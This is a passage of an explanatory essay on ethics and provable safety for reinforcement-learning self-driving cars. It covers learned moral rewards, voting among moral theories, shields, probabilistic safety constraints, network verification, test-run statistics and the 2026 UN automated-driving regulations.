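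*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) argues for a separate rule because a car in normal conditions can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, and so has to weigh claims only when they conflict. It also stresses that the car doesn't reason morally, because people decide in advance which facts about a situation carry moral weight. That is right, but the argument for a separate rule underestimates everyday risk. If a moral rule takes over only when a child appears from behind a van, it is too late to affect the car's speed past the van, which matters more than the choice between braking and swerving.

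### Rewards learned from people

All of these methods require designers to say what counts as harm and how much it matters. Some researchers have tried to learn this from people instead. Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin proposed an early method in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to do. Their program therefore records how people generally act and compares this with how the learner acts. The learner loses points if it often does something that people almost never do, and gains points for doing things that people nearly always do but it has been neglecting.

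The size of the adjustment depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ P_learner(a | s) × ln [P_learner(a | s) / P_human(a | s)]

Suppose a learner drives straight at an injured cat 90% of the time and steers away 10% of the time, while people drive straight only 5% of the time. The divergence between the two is about 2.4, and the penalty is 2.4 times a weight set by the designers. The penalty shrinks as the learner's choices become more like people's, so the reward changes during training. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed reward.

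Wu and Lin trained SARSA learners this way on a toy road. The learners hit far fewer cats than ordinary SARSA learners, with no significant difference in collisions with cars. But the "human" data came from a program written to avoid cats first and cars second. The experiment shows that a learner can pick up a rule someone put into the data, but not that real traffic data contain the right rules. If most drivers pass parked vans at full speed, this method would encourage the car to do the same.

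Mbrice and colleagues asked people for moral judgements directly. Two raters looked at pairs of possible responses to an imminent collision and picked the more ethical one in each pair. A reward model then learned to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

If 80% of answers favour A, the reward for A should be about 1.4 points higher than for B. If the answers are evenly split, the two rewards should be equal. The formula gives the same result whether two raters don't care or strongly disagree. If one insists on sparing the child and the other on sparing the cyclist, the car learns that the choice doesn't matter.

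Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. The learned preferences made up 70% of the reward, and basic safety rules the rest. They didn't let the car brake, reasoning that braking alone would not prevent the collision. But braking could still have made the collision less severe.

The trained policy agreed with the casualty-minimizing answer in only 42.5% of test scenarios, while a program that always swerved left would agree in half of all 200 scenarios. Without the human feedback, agreement peaked at 90.3%, but that figure can't come from the same test, because 90.3% of 40 test scenarios isn't a whole number. It probably comes from training, so comparing the two figures may be misleading.

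Mbrice and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the raters' preferences. They believe that the raters favoured self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the policy faithfully learned these preferences. This could explain a policy that keeps its course too often. However, the trained policy often swerved right but never left, and a dislike of intervening would apply equally to both. A faulty reward model seems at least as likely. The training curves also suggest this, because the learned reward levelled off while the true utilitarian score kept falling.

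The Kantian version agreed with its rule perfectly, but the rule was to keep course in every scenario, so this only checked that the software worked. No figures were kept on how often people agreed with each other, either for the raters' preferences or for the earlier work on the scenario rules.

Disagreement among people is a problem for any method of this kind. In a study described in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), participants decided what an automated car should do in moral dilemmas based on nine features, including the potential victim's gender and whether the victim was a human or an animal. A reward learned from such answers could break the German Ethics Commission's ban on distinctions by gender, even if nobody intended it.

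Some participants also changed their criteria during the study. One realised that new factors mattered when the earlier ones were equal for both groups, while another kept to the same rules throughout. The same person's early and late answers may therefore reflect different principles, and a reward model that averages them may match neither.

### Voting among moral theories

If people disagree about the right moral theory, designers can train a separate set of Q-values for each one and combine them when the car chooses an action. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) is about this problem and draws on earlier work on voting methods and on treating moral theories equally.

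The simplest approach is to give each theory a share of influence and average the values. Take the three manoeuvres from the earlier example again, and suppose the designers divide the influence among three views:

| View | Share | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: smallest total risk | 40% | Wall, third path, brake |
| Worst-off: smallest individual risk | 35% | Third path, wall, brake |
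| Passenger first: passenger's risk counts double | 25% | Brake, third path, wall |

With the earlier risk figures, the weighted average is 0.30 for braking, 0.25 for the wall and 0.22 for the third path, so the car takes the third path. But theories have no common unit. Multiplying all the utilitarian figures by 10 doesn't change the utilitarian view, but it changes the averages to 1.38, 0.97 and 1.16, and the car steers into the wall.

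Voting avoids this because it uses only the rankings. The result depends on the voting method. If each view's weight goes to its top-ranked manoeuvre, the wall wins with 40%. If the manoeuvres are compared in pairs, the third path beats the wall by 60% to 40% and braking by 75% to 25%. The pairwise method seems better here, since the third path ranks first or second in every view. In other cases, however, the pairwise results can form a cycle, in which each manoeuvre loses to another and none wins.

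Rankings also leave out how much worse one manoeuvre is than another. A theory that implies a slight moral difference between two manoeuvres has as much influence as one that implies a grave difference. Designers could give each theory more influence over the decisions where it implies the largest differences and less over the rest, but they would then have to measure those differences, which brings back the problem of a common unit.

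Learning adds another difficulty, similar to the one with separate values for the child and the cyclist. Ordinary Q-learning would estimate each theory's values as if that theory alone determined all later decisions. In the parked-van example, full speed could then be acceptable under both a theory that puts the child first and one that puts the cyclist first, because each theory's values would be calculated as if that theory determined the next manoeuvre. The values must instead be based on the manoeuvre that the vote would produce.

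Somebody also has to set the shares, and small changes to them can alter the decision. If each view's share goes to its top-ranked option, moving three percentage points from the utilitarian view to the worst-off view changes the car's choice from the wall to the third path.

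## What can be guaranteed about a learned policy

Choosing a moral principle doesn't prove that the trained car follows it. Four claims about a trained policy are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a DQN alone provides |
|---|---|---|
| Training has converged | Estimates and choices that stop changing, in several training runs | Curves of the return and the loss |
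| The policy is optimal for its reward | A proof, or a comparison with an exact solution | Nothing, once a network replaces the table |
| The policy never breaks a stated condition | A proof for every situation that a stated model allows | Nothing |
| The policy is morally right | An argument for the reward and the condition | Nothing |

Vakili and colleagues trained their car until its average return stopped improving, which is evidence that training converged but not that the policy is optimal. The convergence theorem for Q-learning would establish both, but it applies only when the values are stored in a table. There is also a bound on how much return a policy can lose because of errors in its estimated values. It applies to networks too, but it requires the size of the largest error, which nobody knows.

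In the parked-van example, a policy can satisfy some of the four claims and not others. If each error is limited to between −1 and 1, the estimates settle on a policy that isn't optimal. If the penalty for a hit is 30 points, the optimal policy is the more dangerous one. A car that always obeys the condition "never leave the lane" brakes at full speed when it should swerve.

### How a shield works

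A *shield* is a separate check that blocks or replaces an action of the learned policy when the action breaks a stated condition. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute one and prove that it works:

1. The designers write the condition in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example, "G ¬collision" means that there is never a collision.
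2. They describe the car's surroundings in a coarse model with finitely many states. The model needs no probabilities, but it must allow everything the real surroundings might do.
3. A program treats driving as a game between the car and its surroundings. It finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the car can keep to the condition forever, whatever the surroundings do.
4. On the road, the shield allows only actions that keep the car in the winning region.

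The third step makes the shield act early. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, the water in a tank has to stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres. The shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A shield for the street with the van would work similarly. Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² without delay, and the model only includes children who step out at least 5 metres in front of it. The car must then pass the van at 32 km/h or less to be able to stop in time (√(2 × 8 × 5) = 8.9 m/s). If it approaches at 50 km/h, the shield has to make it brake at least 7 metres before the stretch where a child might appear. If children may step out 1 metre ahead, the highest safe speed is 14 km/h. If they may step out at any distance, no speed is safe and the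 car can never pass a parked van. A usable shield therefore needs a model that leaves out some things children really do, and choosing what to leave out means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The shield provably keeps the car in the winning region as long as the surroundings behave as the model allows. The car starts in the region, and from every state in it, whatever the surroundings do next, at least one action keeps the car inside, because the program has removed all states where this isn't true. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. Every blocked action could lead to a violation in some world that fits the model, whatever the car did afterwards.

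The guarantee no longer holds if the surroundings behave in a way the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues' program counts such cases as won by the car, so the shield then allows every action. On a real street, designers would need to add a fallback, since the car most needs protection when its model has just turned out to be wrong.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the learner has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe. In the basic version of the second design, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, which would be a poor way to decide whether to endanger a cyclist or a passenger. In Alshiekh and colleagues' better version, the learner ranks its actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A DQN can supply this ranking because it already computes a Q-value for every action. In both versions, the shield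 has to stay on after training, because the learner may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a DQN that steered a simulated car around a block. The state consisted of four numbers describing the car's position and heading, and the network chose among eight headings. The shield had to keep the car from ever hitting a wall. A program computed the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The experiment demonstrates the method well, but modeling children would be much harder than modeling walls.

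### A DQN with a minimum probability of safety

In busy traffic, almost any action could lead to a collision if everyone else behaves badly enough. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, therefore require only a minimum probability of meeting the condition. Before training, a program calculates for every state and action the highest probability of reaching the destination without a collision:

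Safe(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Safe(s′, a′)

If a model of the transition probabilities is available, the Bellman equation without rewards or discounting gives the probability that each action leads to the destination without a collision. The value is set to 1 at the destination and 0 after a collision. The DQN is then restricted to actions whose value exceeds a threshold, both during training and afterwards.

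In the parked-van example, the best action has a 0.7 chance of avoiding a hit in the fast state F and a 0.95 chance in the slow state S. Keeping speed before the van therefore gives a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 chance of avoiding a hit, and slowing down gives a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995 chance. With a threshold of 0.99, the car has to slow down, however many points it would earn for progress by keeping speed. With a threshold of 0.96, both actions are allowed, and the car takes the one with the higher Q-value.

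Bouton and colleagues tested the method with a threshold of 0.9999 on a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. The car could brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. To make the calculation possible, they divided positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 1 or 2 m/s. This gave 204 states for the car, 793 for another car and 145 for a pedestrian. Together these make about 23 million combinations, so they calculated the car's safe actions separately for the other car and for the pedestrian, and allowed only actions that were safe in both calculations.

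The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps per turn in 10,000 simulated runs.

| Method | One pedestrian | One car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
| Ordinary DQN with a collision penalty | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0%, 77.1 steps | 0%, 76.3 steps | 0%, 87.3 steps |
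| DQN restricted to allowed actions | 0%, 17.2 steps | 0%, 22.4 steps | 0%, 28.5 steps |

Even random choices from the list of allowed actions caused no collisions, so the safety comes from the list and not from what the DQN has learned. The DQN makes the car about three to four times faster than random choice. Bouton and colleagues could not get the same result by adjusting the ordinary DQN's collision penalty. When they raised it to five times the reward for reaching the destination, the car stayed where it was.

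However, the 0.9999 threshold doesn't quite provide the guarantee that Bouton and colleagues claim for the trained policy. The calculation assumes that the car takes the safest action at every later step, but the DQN takes whichever allowed action has the highest Q-value. Suppose two decisions in a row each offer a faster action with a 0.00008 chance of a collision. Each action is allowed, because 0.99992 is above 0.9999, but a car that takes both has only a 0.99984 chance of avoiding a collision. Over 28 decisions, the total risk could in principle approach 0.28%, although the test results suggest that it was much lower.

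The guarantee also depends on the model. Bouton and colleagues assume that the car knows exactly where the other driver and the pedestrian intend to go, and their tests seem to use the same model of human behaviour as the calculation. Such a test can't detect whether real pedestrians change direction more often than simulated ones. They say that the model has to be conservative for the result to hold in the real world.

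### When every action breaks the condition

A shield stops helping when no action meets the condition. In state F, both braking and swerving may hit someone, so "never hit anyone" excludes both. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield avoids such states if the car starts in the winning region and the model is right, but if the car ends up in such a state anyway, the shield has no rule for choosing among violations. In Bouton and colleagues' method, the car then takes the action with the highest probability of meeting the condition. In F, it swerves, because swerving has a 0.7 chance of avoiding a hit and braking has only 0.4. For the junction with both a car and a pedestrian, Bouton and colleagues use hard braking instead. They say this is always safe there, but it wouldn't be in F.

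Choosing the action most likely to avoid a collision is itself a moral rule, and a crude one, because it treats all collisions as equally bad. A car following this rule would swerve if braking had a 30% chance of touching a pedestrian at 5 km/h and swerving had a 25% chance of hitting a cyclist at 50 km/h.

Designers can instead list several conditions in order of importance and have the shield give up the least important first. If avoiding injury ranks above avoiding damage and staying in lane, the car would leave its lane and hit a fence to spare the child. The ranking doesn't settle the choice between hitting the child and hitting the cyclist, because both would break the same condition. To make that choice, the shield needs weights for different injuries and people, so designers face the same questions as when they write a reward.

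### Comparing the learned policy with a formula

For unavoidable crashes, designers can aim for the weaker guarantee that the learned policy does no worse than a simpler method. Wang and colleagues built a check for this into the middle vehicle of their three-vehicle emergency-braking system. When an emergency begins, a formula finds the constant braking force with the lowest total harm, and the program predicts how much harm the learned policy would cause. The vehicle follows the learned policy if that policy's predicted harm is no higher than that of the constant force. Otherwise, it brakes with the constant force.

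Wang and colleagues used PPO and SAC, but the check would also work with a DQN because it needs only the actions that the policy would take. To find out whether the check could compensate for a poor policy, they used a PPO policy from before training had converged and tested it over 5,000 episodes with initial gaps of 5 to 10 metres.

| Method | Episodes with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
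| Formula alone | 4,263 (85.3%) | 9.85 |
| Half-trained PPO policy alone | 3,737 (74.7%) | 12.23 |
| Whichever has lower predicted harm | 2,995 (59.9%) | 7.36 |

The half-trained policy had fewer collisions than the formula but caused more harm, because its collisions were worse: harm averaged about 16.4 per episode with a collision, compared with 11.6 for the formula. The combined method did better than either on both measures. With fully trained policies and randomly varied speeds, average harm was about 5.7 for the combined method with SAC and 5.6 with PPO, compared with 9.9 for the formula and 33.6 for full braking.

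Wang and colleagues call the check "provably safe", which is misleading for a method that still crashes in three episodes out of five. What they can prove is that the predicted total harm never exceeds the formula's. Whether the real harm stays below that level depends on several assumptions:

- The front and rear vehicles brake at their full, known capacity until they stop.
- The program knows every vehicle's speed, position and mass, and the delay before each one brakes.
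- All three vehicles stay in one lane.
- The equations for collisions correctly predict the speeds after an impact.
- The square of the relative speed is a good measure of harm.

A small mistake in one of these can matter a great deal. A rear vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres. The extra distance of nearly 7 metres is about as long as the gaps in the tests.

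The check also compares only total harm, not how the harm is divided. If the formula predicts a harm of 5 for each of two vehicles and the learned policy predicts 9 for one and none for the other, the learned policy passes because its total is 9 rather than 10. Two policies can also both pass but protect different people, since PPO and SAC favoured different gaps in one scenario despite having the same reward.

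### Proving a property of the network

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the trained network itself. In *formal verification*, they specify a region of inputs and a statement about the outputs, and a program either proves that the statement is true for every input in the region or finds a counterexample. For a DQN, the region might be "a child in the road 5 to 12 metres ahead", and the statement might be "braking has a higher Q-value than keeping speed".

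Suppose a tiny network has a single hidden unit and computes the lead of braking over keeping speed as

lead = 6 − 2 × max(0, x − 10)

where x is the distance to the child in metres. Up to 10 metres, the unit outputs 0 and the lead is 6 points. Beyond 10 metres, the lead is 26 − 2x, which is smallest at the far end of the region. At 12 metres it is still 2 points, so the statement is true for every distance from 5 to 12 metres. For a region that extends to 14 metres, it is false, because the lead at 13.5 metres is −1. Tests at 6, 9 and 12 metres would not have found this mistake.

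Larger networks are harder to verify because each hidden unit can be on or off, so every added unit doubles the number of combinations. Bouton and colleagues' DQN has three layers of 32 units, which gives 2⁹⁶ combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Verification programs such as Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoid checking most of them because many units can't switch within a small region of inputs. Early programs could handle a few hundred units. Newer ones can handle far larger networks, but mostly for very small regions. A driving network with three layers of 256 units is small enough to try to verify, but a proof for every arrangement of people on a street may still take too long.

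According to Bouton and colleagues, another drawback of verifying a finished policy is that the designers have to start again if they find a fault, and nothing ensures that the next network will be free of faults. A restriction on the available actions instead applies from the beginning of training.

A proof about the network covers only one decision at a time. Even if the car always brakes when a child is less than 12 metres ahead, it may be going too fast to stop in time. To prove that the car won't hit the child, engineers have to combine the network with a model of the brakes, the road and her movements, and the proof then depends on that model.

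Specifying which inputs represent a pedestrian is also hard. With an object list, designers can write "type = pedestrian, distance from 5 to 12 metres", but the proof then covers only people whom the perception system has correctly recognised. A camera image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 colour values, and nobody can write a formula that selects exactly the images containing a pedestrian, because that formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector. Engineers can still try to prove, as described earlier, that small changes to one particular image don't alter the decision, but such a proof doesn't cover the same person in a different coat or half hidden by a van.

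Some moral requirements are easier to verify, such as the requirement that a person's height not affect the decision. If the object list includes height, a program can try to prove that two copies of the network always choose the same manoeuvre when they receive states that differ only in that height. A proof would be stronger evidence than a test with a few simulated people.

### What clean test runs establish

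When a proof isn't feasible, designers have to rely on tests. Suppose a car completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 5,000 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.0006, or one failure in about 1,700 runs. With one failure in 5,000 runs, the limit rises to about 0.00095. Bouton and colleagues' 10,000 clean runs give a limit of 0.0003, which is too high to confirm the intended rate of 0.0001. Confirming it would take 30,000 clean runs. They acknowledge that collisions might occur in a longer test.

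The limit applies only to the kinds of situation that the test includes, in the same proportions. If only 50 of 5,000 clean runs take place at night, the failure rate at night could still be as high as 6%. The runs also have to be independent. Designers learn much less from a hundred slightly different versions of one street scene than from a hundred different streets.

Choosing the version of a network that did best in testing can make that version look safer than it is. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 0.0006, and each is tested on its own set of 5,000 runs. Each has about a 5% chance of finishing with no failures, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If designers keep that version and report its result, they greatly overstate its safety. They can avoid this by choosing a version first and then testing it on new runs. If they retrain the network later, they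 have to test it again.

A test can't establish that a policy is morally right, because somebody first has to decide what counts as a failure. If only injuries count, a car that always puts the risk on cyclists can have the same failure rate as one that spreads it more evenly.

### The evidence that regulators require

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two parallel sets of rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a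 wider group that includes the United States and China.

The binding version is not yet in force. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it should take effect around the end of January 2027. Countries outside that agreement have to write their own rules. China is already drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

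The central document under both sets of rules is the *safety case*, in which a manufacturer sets out its safety claims, with the arguments and evidence for them. The safety case has to show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system. It must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and prove that its simulators are credible. Once the cars are in use, it has to monitor them and report significant safety events. The cars must record safety-related data.

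Regulators don't prescribe a particular failure rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the January draft set no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no specific technology. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the drafts rely less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to show that their systems meet the level of a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better.

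This flexibility is reasonable, because test runs alone would rarely be enough for a safety case and training curves would add very little. Suppose careful drivers cause one death per 100 million kilometres. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 300 million kilometres without a death to show that its car is at least as safe, and it might have to start again after an important change to the software. But the flexibility also leaves much to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. If a manufacturer submitted the proof for a shield, for example, the reviewer would have to decide whether the shield's model of children near parked vans is cautious enough.

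The draft rules barely address who should bear the risk in a dilemma. Sidley quotes a requirement that, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The requirement doesn't specify whether severity means the total harm or the harm to the person worst affected. In the earlier example with the wall, one manufacturer's car could steer into the wall, another's could take the third path, and both manufacturers could argue that they had met the requirement.
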